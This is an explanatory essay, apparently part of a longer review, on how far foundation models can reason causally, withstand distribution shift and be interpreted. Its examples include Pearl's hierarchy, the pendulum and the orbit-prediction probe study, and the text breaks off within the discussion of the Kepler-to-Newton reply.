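# Limits of foundation models for scientific reasoning: causal inference, distribution shift and interpretability

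## What would a model need in order to reason about a physical or living system?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many different tasks. Scientists use foundation models to search the literature, write analysis code, forecast the motion of fluids and predict the shapes of proteins. Much of this works well, but three worries recur: that the models mistake correlation for cause, that they fail in conditions unlike those they learned from, and that nobody can tell what a given prediction is based on. *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) names the same three as difficulties of data-driven science in general, so foundation models inherited them. The idea of a mechanism connects all three. A mechanism is a rule by which one quantity depends on others, and it keeps holding when somebody intervenes to change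 one of those others.

### Two kinds of foundation model

Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, developers hide part of a large dataset from the model and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) until it predicts the hidden part well. The hidden part is typically the next word in text, or the next frame in video or simulations. Nobody has to label the data, because they already contain the answers. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

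A *language model* learns mainly from text. Current examples include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic trained the preceding version, Fable 5.1, on public internet material, other public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, then fine-tuned it into an assistant, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). A language model that also runs code or experiments is an *agent*. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 64.8%, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

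A *scientific foundation model* learns mainly from scientific data. One example is Walrus, which has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 19 simulated physical scenarios, including scattering sound waves and shearing fluids. It was pretrained to predict how the next frame would differ from the last one. *Frozen in Time* (Mian, Cranmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of fine-tuning experiments on Walrus. Liu and colleagues also count AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a foundation model.

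Fine-tuning can require very little data. In *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (2026), Walrus needed only two experimental samples to capture, at least qualitatively, the complicated starting conditions of a real experiment. But fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on scenarios it handled before. When Mian and colleagues fine-tuned Walrus on simulated flow around a cylinder, its one-step errors on the original scenarios grew by as much as 35 times within 20 passes through the new data.

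### One drug, three questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. *Association* is about what we can infer from one observation about another. *Intervention* is about what would happen if somebody acted. A *counterfactual* is about what would have happened in a past case had something been different. Pearl (2018) argues in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* that information from a lower level cannot by itself answer a question from a higher one.

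Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through an invented medical case in which the three levels give widely different answers. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a deadly disease. Nobody can observe the resistance directly, but 95% of resistant people have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors prescribe a drug for high blood pressure, which goes to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. The drug raises survival among resistant patients from 70% to 100% and lowers it among everyone else from 30% to zero.

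| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many treated patients survive, and how many untreated? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone got the drug, and if no one did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would the drug have saved? | about 2% |

Anyone who read only the hospital records would think the drug excellent. Yet giving it to everyone would kill more people than withholding it from everyone. The arithmetic behind this is simple: resistant people make up 74% of the treated patients and only 5% of the untreated ones, so a comparison of the two groups mostly measures resistance. Resistance is a *confounder* here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. (It affects treatment by way of blood pressure, and survival directly.)

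Only the counterfactual answer shows that hardly any of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, and that about 89% of the untreated survivors would have died of it. So the doctors were choosing well whom to treat. Under their choices, 44% of the population survives, more than if they had treated everyone or no one.

All of these numbers come from one object, a *structural causal model*. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, of the form

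$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of the variable $v_i$ and $u_i$ for whatever influences it from outside the model. A probability distribution over those outside influences completes the definition. The arrow matters: the equation computes the left side from the right side and never the other way round. In the drug example there is an equation for blood pressure, one for treatment and one for survival.

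An intervention is then an edit to the equations. To work out do(X = 1), "give everybody the drug", we replace the equation that describes how doctors prescribe with X = 1 and leave the other equations alone. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.74, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.25. A randomised trial makes the same edit in the real world by replacing the doctors' judgement with a coin toss. *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models* (Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues, 2024) describes a melanoma trial as a measurement of do("Treat with Vemurafenib"). Sometimes a trial is unnecessary. Somebody who had recorded blood pressure, and who knew how the doctors used it, could compare patients with the same blood pressure and recover the 25% from the records alone. An effect is called *identifiable* if the data and the causal assumptions together determine it.

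No trial can show whether a patient who died would have survived with treatment, because nobody can go back and treat that patient. Answering such a counterfactual question requires the equations that describe the system, or at least some of their properties. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes questions about interventions, which typically concern the future, from counterfactual questions, which concern the past.

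The same levels apply inside a cell, though less neatly. The proteins Raf, MEK and ERK are part of a signalling chain in which each activates the next. Raf activity correlates with MEK activity, which is an association. Disabling Raf with the gene-editing tool CRISPR lowers ERK activity, which is the result of an intervention. As an example of a counterfactual, Lobentanzer and colleagues ask whether blocking Raf would reduce ERK activation if the medium around the cells contained a certain growth factor. Strictly speaking, this is still a question about an intervention, but in a different medium. It becomes a counterfactual when someone asks it about the same cells they have already measured without the growth factor.

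### When conditions change

The 74% is a good prediction as long as doctors keep prescribing as they do now, and an insurer estimating how many treated patients will survive next year should use it. If a health official orders the drug for everyone, survival among the treated drops to 25%. The order causes a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it.

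Distribution shifts differ a good deal in how much harm they do, and it helps to separate three sorts.

- **A new mix of familiar inputs.** The rules stay the same and every kind of case occurred in the training data, but the proportions change. Suppose that half of the patients are resistant, and not a quarter. A model that has resistance among its inputs stays correct for each kind of patient. A model that knows only who took the drug still predicts 74% survival among the treated, where the true figure is now about 90%.
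- **Inputs beyond the training range.** The rules stay the same, but the model has to apply them where it has no examples, such as at twice the highest dose on record.
- **A changed mechanism.** One of the rules is different. The disease mutates, say, and resistance no longer protects anyone.

These changes are hard to tell apart from the observed data alone. If survival among treated patients falls from 74% to 25%, the cause could be the official's order, in which case the drug works exactly as before, or a spoiled batch of the drug. Each would need a different remedy. Pearl argues that a change in observed associations does not identify the mechanism responsible, so robustness in its broadest form requires a causal model of the environment.

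Real cases also tend to combine several kinds of shift. Walrus's pretraining data contained no flow around cylinders and no laboratory measurements. Applying it to a real cylinder experiment therefore changes both the physical situation and the process that produces the data, from a numerical solver to a camera that tracks particles in a fluid.

### The pendulum

A pendulum is about the simplest physical system in which all of this appears. Gravity pulls the weight (the bob) back towards the lowest point, and without friction the angle θ from the vertical obeys

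$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta,$$

where g is the strength of gravity and L the length of the rod. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ. With that replacement the time for one full swing back and forth, the period, comes out as $T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, whatever the width of the swing. At larger angles sin θ falls well short of θ, so the restoring pull is weaker than the small-angle formula assumes and the swing takes longer. For a rod of one metre:

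| Largest angle from the vertical | True period | Excess over the small-swing period |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.007 s | 0.05% |
| 10° | 2.010 s | 0.2% |
| 45° | 2.086 s | 4% |
| 90° | 2.368 s | 18% |

Now train a model on swings under 10 degrees. It can treat the period as a constant and never be wrong by more than about 0.2%. If the measurements are noisier than that, the data contain next to no evidence against the constant rule, and which rule the model ends up with depends on its *inductive bias*, the kind of pattern that a learning system tends to adopt when the data allow several. At 90 degrees the difference is no longer subtle. The constant rule misses a period that is 18% longer than the small-swing one, while a model that had found the equation with sin θ in it would be right at both angles. (Whether 0.2% is small depends on the use, of course. A clock that is off by that much drifts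 by more than two and a half minutes a day.)

A shift from mostly 2-degree swings to mostly 9-degree swings changes only the mix of inputs, and the constant rule still works. A 90-degree swing is outside the training range. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, every period is roughly two and a half times as long. For a model trained only on data from Earth, this is a changed mechanism. But if the model had g as an input, the Moon's gravity would be an input value outside the training range. The type of shift therefore depends on the model's input variables as well as on the world.

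Confounding can also mislead a model of a physical system. Suppose a workshop fits heavier bobs to longer pendulum rods. In its records, weight predicts the period very well, and a model could rely on weight alone. If someone then fits a heavier bob of the same shape without changing the rod, the period stays the same, but the model would predict a longer one. Weight was a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts well in the training data without being part of the mechanism of interest.

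### What a look inside could add

*Interpretability* here means evidence about which quantities and rules a model uses. At angles under 10 degrees, with noisy measurements, the constant rule and the true equation make practically the same predictions, so accuracy tests in that range can't distinguish them, but inspecting the model might. We would look for anything inside the model that behaves like sin θ, and check whether its output changes when the weight changes but the length does not. A language model's written explanation, even a plausible one, is weaker evidence because it may not match the computation behind the answer. How far inspection can get with a billion-parameter model is an open question.

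Sometimes a model's predictions make its failure obvious. Mian and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Walrus on real cylinder flow, where vortices peel off behind the cylinder in a steady rhythm, but the predicted flow froze. The model had adopted the shortcut of predicting almost no change from frame to frame. They suspect that the way this version rescales its inputs is to blame. It is harder to notice that a pendulum model relies on the weight of the bob, because its predictions look accurate until someone changes the bob.

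This matters most to people who act on predictions. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a report for the US Department of Energy, warns that models can reproduce passively observed data but fail when the system is perturbed. When an operator has to decide whether to change a setting on a reactor or a power grid, the report calls for both predictive accuracy and evidence that the model stays correct under such interventions.

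Bareinboim and colleagues assume, in their definition of a structural causal model, that each mechanism stays fixed unless someone intervenes on it. This assumption is the reason to treat causal inference, distribution shift and interpretability together. A model that contains the pendulum equation can predict what happens when someone shortens the rod and, for the same reason, what happens at an angle that was not in its training data. If inspection could establish that the model contains the equation, there would be grounds for trusting both predictions before testing them.

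Pearl went further in 2018 and postulated that machines need explicit causal models to overcome three obstacles: adaptability, explainability and the understanding of cause and effect. The pendulum example doesn't support a claim that strong. For swings under 10 degrees, the constant rule is good enough for most purposes, and a model without the mechanism can be useful for years if the swings stay in that range and nobody changes the rod. Having the mechanism also doesn't protect a model when the mechanism itself changes. Language models don't fit neatly into Pearl's argument either, because it concerns systems that learn only from passive observation, and the text they learn from includes many reports by people who ran experiments.

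## Can cause and effect be learned from observation alone?

A biologist records whether each of two genes, X and Y, is on or off in a very large number of cells. X is on in half of the cells, and Y matches X in 90% of all cells. She wants to know how often Y would be on if she switched X on in every cell. At least two different systems could have produced her records.

In system A, a fair coin flip determines whether X is on, and Y copies X with probability 0.9. In system B, a fair coin flip determines whether a hidden regulator U is on. X always copies U, Y copies U with probability 0.9, and X has no effect on Y.

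| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for X | X ← coin | X ← U |
| Equation for Y | Y ← X, flipped in 10% of cells | Y ← U, flipped in 10% of cells |
| Both genes on | 45% | 45% |
| Both genes off | 45% | 45% |
| Only X on | 5% | 5% |
| Only Y on | 5% | 5% |
| Y on, among cells where X happens to be on | 90% | 90% |
| Y on, if someone switches X on in every cell | 90% | 50% |

The last row comes from replacing the equation for X with X = 1. In system A, Y copies X, which is now always on, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9. In system B, Y still copies U, which is on in half of the cells, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

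Observing a billion more cells would only make the same four percentages more precise. An experiment on twenty cells would distinguish system A from system B far better. If X were switched on in all twenty, Y should be on in about 18 under system A and about 10 under system B. System B would produce 18 or more only about once in 5,000 experiments.

The records do narrow the answer a little. In the half of the cells where X was already on, switching it on changes nothing, and those cells contribute 0.45 to the probability. The records don't show what Y would do in the other half, so those cells could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. The answer therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95, and for every value in that range, some possible system fits the records perfectly.

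### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the two systems are typical. They showed, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that for almost every structural causal model, observations leave some questions about interventions open, and even a complete set of experiments leaves some counterfactual questions open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

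Observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention. Whatever the true model is, another model produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. When the variables depend on one another, the proof constructs this second model much as system B was constructed, by attributing all the dependence to one hidden common cause. Experiments, however, can sometimes determine counterfactuals, as they would if Y always copied X without error.

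The theorem holds under mild conditions. It assumes that there are finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and that no variable causes itself by way of others. It allows hidden common causes. The most important condition is that the analyst knows nothing about the equations. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses topology to reach a similar conclusion, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligible in the topological sense.

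The theorem rules out causal inference with no causal assumptions, but a modest assumption can be enough. People sometimes take the theorem as proof that observational data are useless for causal questions, a reading that Bareinboim and colleagues warn against in a footnote.

### What an assumption can add

In the previous section's drug example, comparing patients with the same blood pressure was enough to recover the effect of treating everyone. Write X = 1 for treatment, Y = 1 for survival and z for a blood pressure reading. The *back-door formula* is

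$$P(Y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

Everything on the right-hand side is available from hospital records. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of the population, and all of the treated patients who have it survive. Among treated patients with normal blood pressure, 1.64% survive. The formula gives

$$1 \times 0.2375 + 0.0164 \times 0.7625 = 0.25,$$

which is the survival rate that a trial would find if everyone took the drug. The misleading 74% comes from the same two survival rates, but weighted by the 73.7% of treated patients who had high blood pressure, where the formula uses 23.75%.

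Bareinboim and colleagues derive the formula for systems in which the analyst has recorded every common cause, and they adjust for all variables that the treatment doesn't affect. In the drug example, adjusting for blood pressure is enough. Nobody recorded patients' resistance to the disease, but it affects the doctors' decision only through blood pressure, so among patients with the same blood pressure the treatment is as good as random. No calculation on the records can confirm this.

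The formula also requires patients of every kind to appear both with and without treatment. System B does not meet this condition. Even if the biologist could measure U, she would never find a cell with the regulator off and X on, and the formula requires data on how Y behaves in such cells. She would instead need to know that X has no influence on Y.

Even when we know which variables affect which, observations may not determine the size of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models in which X affects Y and a hidden common cause affects both. The models have the same causal diagram and produce the same observations, yet P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

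Experiments can replace some of the assumptions. Lobentanzer and colleagues use the proteins Raf, MEK and ERK to show how an intervention eliminates candidate diagrams. A signalling chain from Raf through MEK to ERK implies the same pattern of correlations as the reverse chain. But if blocking MEK with a drug lowers ERK activity and leaves Raf activity unchanged, the reverse chain can be ruled out. This reasoning ignores feedback, which is common in real cells.

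### Causal claims in text

Pearl concluded that a system which only optimises a property of observed data, whatever the property, cannot go beyond the level of association. The theorem doesn't prove this for language models, because it applies to recordings of the variables themselves, such as the states of X and Y in many cells. The sentence "we switched X on and Y did not change" is observational data to a language model, but it reports the result of an experiment, and it alone would be enough to rule out system A.

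Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem but argue that it leads to less than one might hope. Their example is the relation between altitude and temperature. A scientist can work it out from measurements on many mountains, or read in an encyclopedia that it gets colder as you go up. The paper defines a *meta* structural causal model as one whose observational data contain the answers to interventional questions about another model. An encyclopedia is close to a set of observations from such a model.

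"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if its training data contained the fact and reciting it minimised the model's training error. On this view, the model is a "causal parrot" that has learned correlations between questions and causal statements. Because encyclopedias and forums also contain false statements, its answers will sometimes be wrong.

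Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved this. A proof would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training text, and showing that the correct answers were also the ones with the lowest training error. They consider both infeasible or close to it, so they tested only whether models of the time gave correct answers. One of their results fits poorly with the strict version of the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, about which the training text contains no causal facts. The model may still have picked up a general rule from text (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C), but applying a rule to new cases goes beyond repeating causal facts from the training text.

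Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) drew a more hopeful lesson from language models' high scores on causal benchmarks. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, describe that work as studying what the models know about real-world causes and suggesting that this knowledge could serve as a prior, a starting assumption for causal analysis. Both this camp and the one that calls the models "parrots" accept that they hold many causal facts that people established first. A recited fact can still be useful. The back-door formula requires facts such as "doctors prescribe this drug for high blood pressure", which hospital records can't supply. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, took roughly this middle position. They judged that the models of the day could answer from existing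 causal knowledge like "combined domain experts", but could not yet answer satisfactorily when the task was to discover something new.

### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

So the real disagreement is about systems that nobody has written about. A model whose training text never mentioned genes X and Y cannot repeat a known answer about whether X affects Y, but it could still have learned from text how to find out, by switching X on and checking whether Y changes.

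Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system can learn that strategy from passive data. They trained a neural network to imitate recordings of an expert working on systems of five variables, with new causal links each time. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the best intervention for raising one particular variable. In the training recordings, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but in the test systems D was the strongest influence on E. When the network made its own interventions in the test systems, it found this link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy significantly better than they matched simpler ones, such as relying on correlations or repeating the action that had given the highest value so far.

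None of this contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem. In a follow-up experiment, the network needed to intervene at test time, not just observe. It had passively learned a procedure, which was easy to imitate because the first half was always the same and the interventions then provided the information needed to choose well.

Another of their experiments is closer to the two gene systems. In its training data, the object that earned a reward always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so nothing in the data showed which property mattered. Some networks also learned to predict short written explanations during training, which supplied the missing assumption. These networks later relied on the property their explanations had mentioned, such as shape or texture.

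Lampinen and colleagues also gave four worked examples of experiments on objects like these to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Of the objects' three properties, only two ever mattered in the examples, and the test depended on the third. Chinchilla solved the new case only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The paper is partly a reply to the parrot argument, and it argues that experimental data in a scientific paper do not become observational when we read the paper instead of writing it.

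It is uncertain how far this carries over to real science, because the systems had only a handful of variables and no feedback, the expert in the recordings never chose a poor experiment, and there were few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models trained partly by interaction to do better.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

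In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a system needs causal knowledge to cope with a wide enough range of new conditions, and that no other inductive bias is enough. They use "agent" to mean anything that chooses a decision in order to do well by some measure, which includes classifiers as well as language models with tools.

*Regret* is the amount by which an agent's expected score falls short of the best achievable one. If an agent has zero regret under every shift in a certain large class, then someone who sees only its decisions under those shifts can reconstruct the causal diagram, and all the probabilities, for the variables that affect the score. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal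 model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The two gene systems illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose an agent guesses whether Y is on, without seeing either gene, and scores a point when it is right. A technician forces Y off with probability q and otherwise switches X on, and the agent knows q. In system A, Y is then on with probability 0.9(1 − q), so the best guess changes from "on" to "off" when q passes 4/9. In system B, the probability is 0.5(1 − q), so "off" is the best guess as soon as q exceeds zero. By varying q and noting when the agent's guess changes, an outsider can work out P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) without seeing a cell. Richens and Everitt apply this method systematically to every variable that matters.

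The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- **The class of shifts is very large.** The agent must cope with *local interventions* on every variable in its environment, including ones it can't observe, and with random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant to it.
- **The agent knows which shift has occurred.** This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it also needs when nobody tells it.
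- **The agent's decision doesn't change the things it is scored on.** Predicting which patients will survive qualifies. Choosing their treatment does not, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended.
- **The best decision depends on the environment.** Otherwise a fixed habit would do.
- **The environment is not finely balanced.** In rare cases a variable can change without affecting the expected score, and then the agent's decisions carry no information about it.

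The theorem gives no reason to think that current models are robust in the required sense, or that training will make them so. Richens and Everitt themselves point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Together with the hierarchy theorem, their result implies that, without further assumptions, no training method can turn the biologist's records into an agent that handles every intervention on the two genes, because such an agent would have to identify which system it is in. Similarly, to handle arbitrary shifts in both inputs and labels, an ordinary classifier must identify which causes the other.

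An agent that copes with only a few shifts may need correspondingly little causal knowledge. In the theorem, "has learned a causal model" means that the model can be recovered from the agent's decisions. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find a causal diagram in the network's internal activity.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) presents a similar theorem for goal-directed agents whose actions do change their surroundings. But it also shows that an optimal agent doesn't need to learn how its actions move the world from one state to the next if it is myopic, meaning that it considers only the immediate outcome. The paper suggests that there may be a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents, in which each kind of capability requires a certain degree of causal knowledge. Asking how much causal knowledge a capability requires seems better than asking whether a model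 "has causality".

### Does causal confusion limit scaling?

Developers have improved foundation models largely by scaling, which means using more data, parameters and computation with the same training goal. A model is *causally confused* if it misrepresents what causes what. There is an argument that scaling can't correct this, even with unlimited data.

The drug example can be extended to two hospitals of equal size. The first has the original mix of patients, and 74% of those treated survive. At the second, half of the patients are resistant, and about 90% of those treated survive. If a model is trained on the pooled records and its only input is whether a patient took the drug, it learns the average survival among all treated patients, about 84%, which is wrong at both hospitals. More records from the same two hospitals wouldn't fix this, but labelling each record with its hospital would,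 because the model could then learn the two rates separately. The label corrects only the forecast, though. It doesn't show what would happen if the hospitals gave everyone the drug, in which case survival would be 25% at the first and 50% at the second.

The error matters most when a system trained to predict begins to act. A system that has learned that Y is on in 90% of the cells where X is on may switch X on and predict that Y will follow, treating its own action as one more observation. Ortega and colleagues, whose work Lampinen and colleagues discuss, studied this problem in models that predict sequences. Their proposed remedy requires an expert whom the system can consult during training, not just recordings.

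Several replies deserve a hearing. One is that large models see much more than a single column of treatments. Given a few hundred records from a new hospital, a model could estimate how many patients there are resistant, without anyone naming resistance as a variable. That is a fair point about forecasts. It does less for interventions, because several hidden causes might explain the same records. (Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors that he couldn't see, but he did it by choosing which pea plants to cross.)

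A related reply is that shallow correlations compress a large and varied dataset poorly, so a bigger model trained to fit all of it should replace them with the real causal structure. This can work if the variety in the data reveals the difference between the two, as when survival among the treated varies between hospitals. It fails for the two genes because changing how often the coin comes up heads changes systems A and B in exactly the same way, and Y still matches X in 90% of cells in both.

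For language models, the most persuasive reply is that predicting what scientists write rewards a model for learning what they know about causes and how they argue from an experiment to a conclusion. People also get most of their science from books. But a model can learn the causal account and still keep the spurious correlation, and a low training error doesn't show which it will use in an unfamiliar case.

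Finally, developers also train models after pretraining. If fine-tuning repeats the same kind of prediction on newer records, the model will learn the new hospital's correlations and fail again at the next one. By contrast, training in which the model acts and sees the consequences supplies interventions. None of these theorems establishes how much of this training a model would need to distinguish causation from correlation, which is an empirical question.

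The argument therefore applies most strongly to models that learn only from passive recordings of a system, such as gene activity in undisturbed cells. It need not apply to simulated data. If researchers choose a simulator's settings at random, no hidden common cause can link those settings to the outcome, so the data are as good as data from an experiment on the simulated world.

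## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the underlying law?

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. That was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it gave no reason for the motion. Isaac Newton supplied one decades later, a force of gravity between any two bodies,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

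where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, and so do the tides. But someone who checks only the predicted positions of a single planet can't tell whether the forecaster used Kepler's rule or Newton's.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity. Because they drew the masses and starting conditions at random, hidden common causes can't explain the model's failure to learn the law.

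### A model that predicts orbits

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest. Coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own *token*, equivalent to a word in a language model. They trained the transformer, which had 109 million parameters, on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

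On solar systems that were not in the training data, the model's predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in the true values. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was still only about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet has not moved.

### The inductive bias probe

The test for Newton's law, which Vafa and colleagues call an *inductive bias probe*, examines what the model learns next. Unlike ordinary probes, it doesn't read the model's internal activity. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should have an inductive bias towards patterns that depend on masses, positions and velocities. Together, these make up the *state* of a solar system, which is enough to compute its future.

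A toy problem from the same paper shows how the method works. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and at each step it goes left, goes right or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. After pretraining a model on such sequences, the researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled examples and use it to label others. They repeat this for 100 random labellings, starting from the same pretrained model each time. If the model keeps track of position, it should give the two sequences matching labels every time.

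Two scores measure this:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Here φ(x) is the state that sequence x leads to, and $\hat m_D$ is the model after fine-tuning on dataset D. R-IB is high if the model tends to give the same label to sequences that lead to the same state, and D-IB is high if it tends to give different labels to sequences that lead to different states. Both scores are needed because a model that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect R-IB. The reported scores are rescaled so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 a perfect one.

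For orbits, the labels are numbers. Each of 100 small datasets gives 100 sequences a value that depends linearly on the true state. After fine-tuning on each dataset, the researchers measure how alike the model's predictions are for a pair of new inputs:

$$\hat I(x, x') = -\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x) - \hat m_D(x'))^2\big].$$

The same test on an *oracle*, a simple predictor that receives the true state, shows which pairs of orbits should get similar predictions. Unlike the oracle, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

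### Five samples, five wrong laws

Force is a more familiar quantity to test. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. Its forces at the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the model's predictions and got five different formulas. None was Newton's. One was

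$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

and three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. When the predictions came from an oracle, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

The five formulas all describe the same fine-tuned model. They do not show that the network stores five laws, because a search for short formulas can return almost anything when the predictions are bad. The safe conclusion is that the model did not generalise by Newton's law.

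The comparison with the oracle is also not quite fair. A planet much lighter than its star follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass, so its positions don't reveal its mass, which the oracle was given. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which in principle is enough to work out the missing constant. A rerun answers the objection better because it used 10 million systems of two bodies with comparable masses, which both move visibly around their common centre. Their positions determine both masses, since the ratio of their distances from the centre gives the ratio of the masses and the period gives their sum. The recovered law was still wrong, with force proportional to $m_1/e^r$.

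### Enough of the board to make a legal move

The three test cases were orbits, the walker and the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Five network designs learned each task by predicting the next move. For the walker with five positions, every model's top prediction was always a legal move. In Othello, it was legal at least 99% of the time.

They did much worse on the probe. For the walker, the transformer reached an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68, while an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, reached 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining on 20 million games had therefore made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart.

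Results from Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to track the legal next moves instead of the full board. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves. For such pairs the transformer's D-IB was 0.46, against 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, and it was lower for pairs with the same legal moves in all five model designs and both tasks. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. This fits the goal of predicting the next move, because a transformer can reread the whole game at every turn and so can ignore a difference between two boards until it affects the next move.

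Pretraining did help all five designs identify which colour had more discs, and it also helped on two similar tasks. After fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer answered the disc question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without pretraining.

Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores also do better on these new tasks, but their published results don't show this. They cite correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with a combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but their table omits the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives roughly −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks, so a higher combined score went with *lower* accuracy. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, but the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained models. The probe may still measure something worth knowing.

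The paper's appendix reports a small experiment on language models, whose training text certainly included Newton's law. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining force values. The models were told that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to recover Newton's law. Training on text about the law evidently did not ensure that these models recognised a case of it. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

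### The reply: from Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept the failure and trace it to how the model was built. They first suspected the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, each bin is represented by 768 random numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more similar than distant ones, and the model has to learn from data which bins lie next to each other. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from a bin's 768 numbers has an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit comes out as four fuzzy clusters.

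Liu and colleagues call this poor map of space a "deal breaker", because without distances there can be no law of gravity. That seems too strong, since a model that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must have good information about space somewhere. They concede that this information might be stored in a nonlinear form. Still, a bad map at the input could make it harder for the model to learn a law that depends on distance.

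In a simpler experiment on sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

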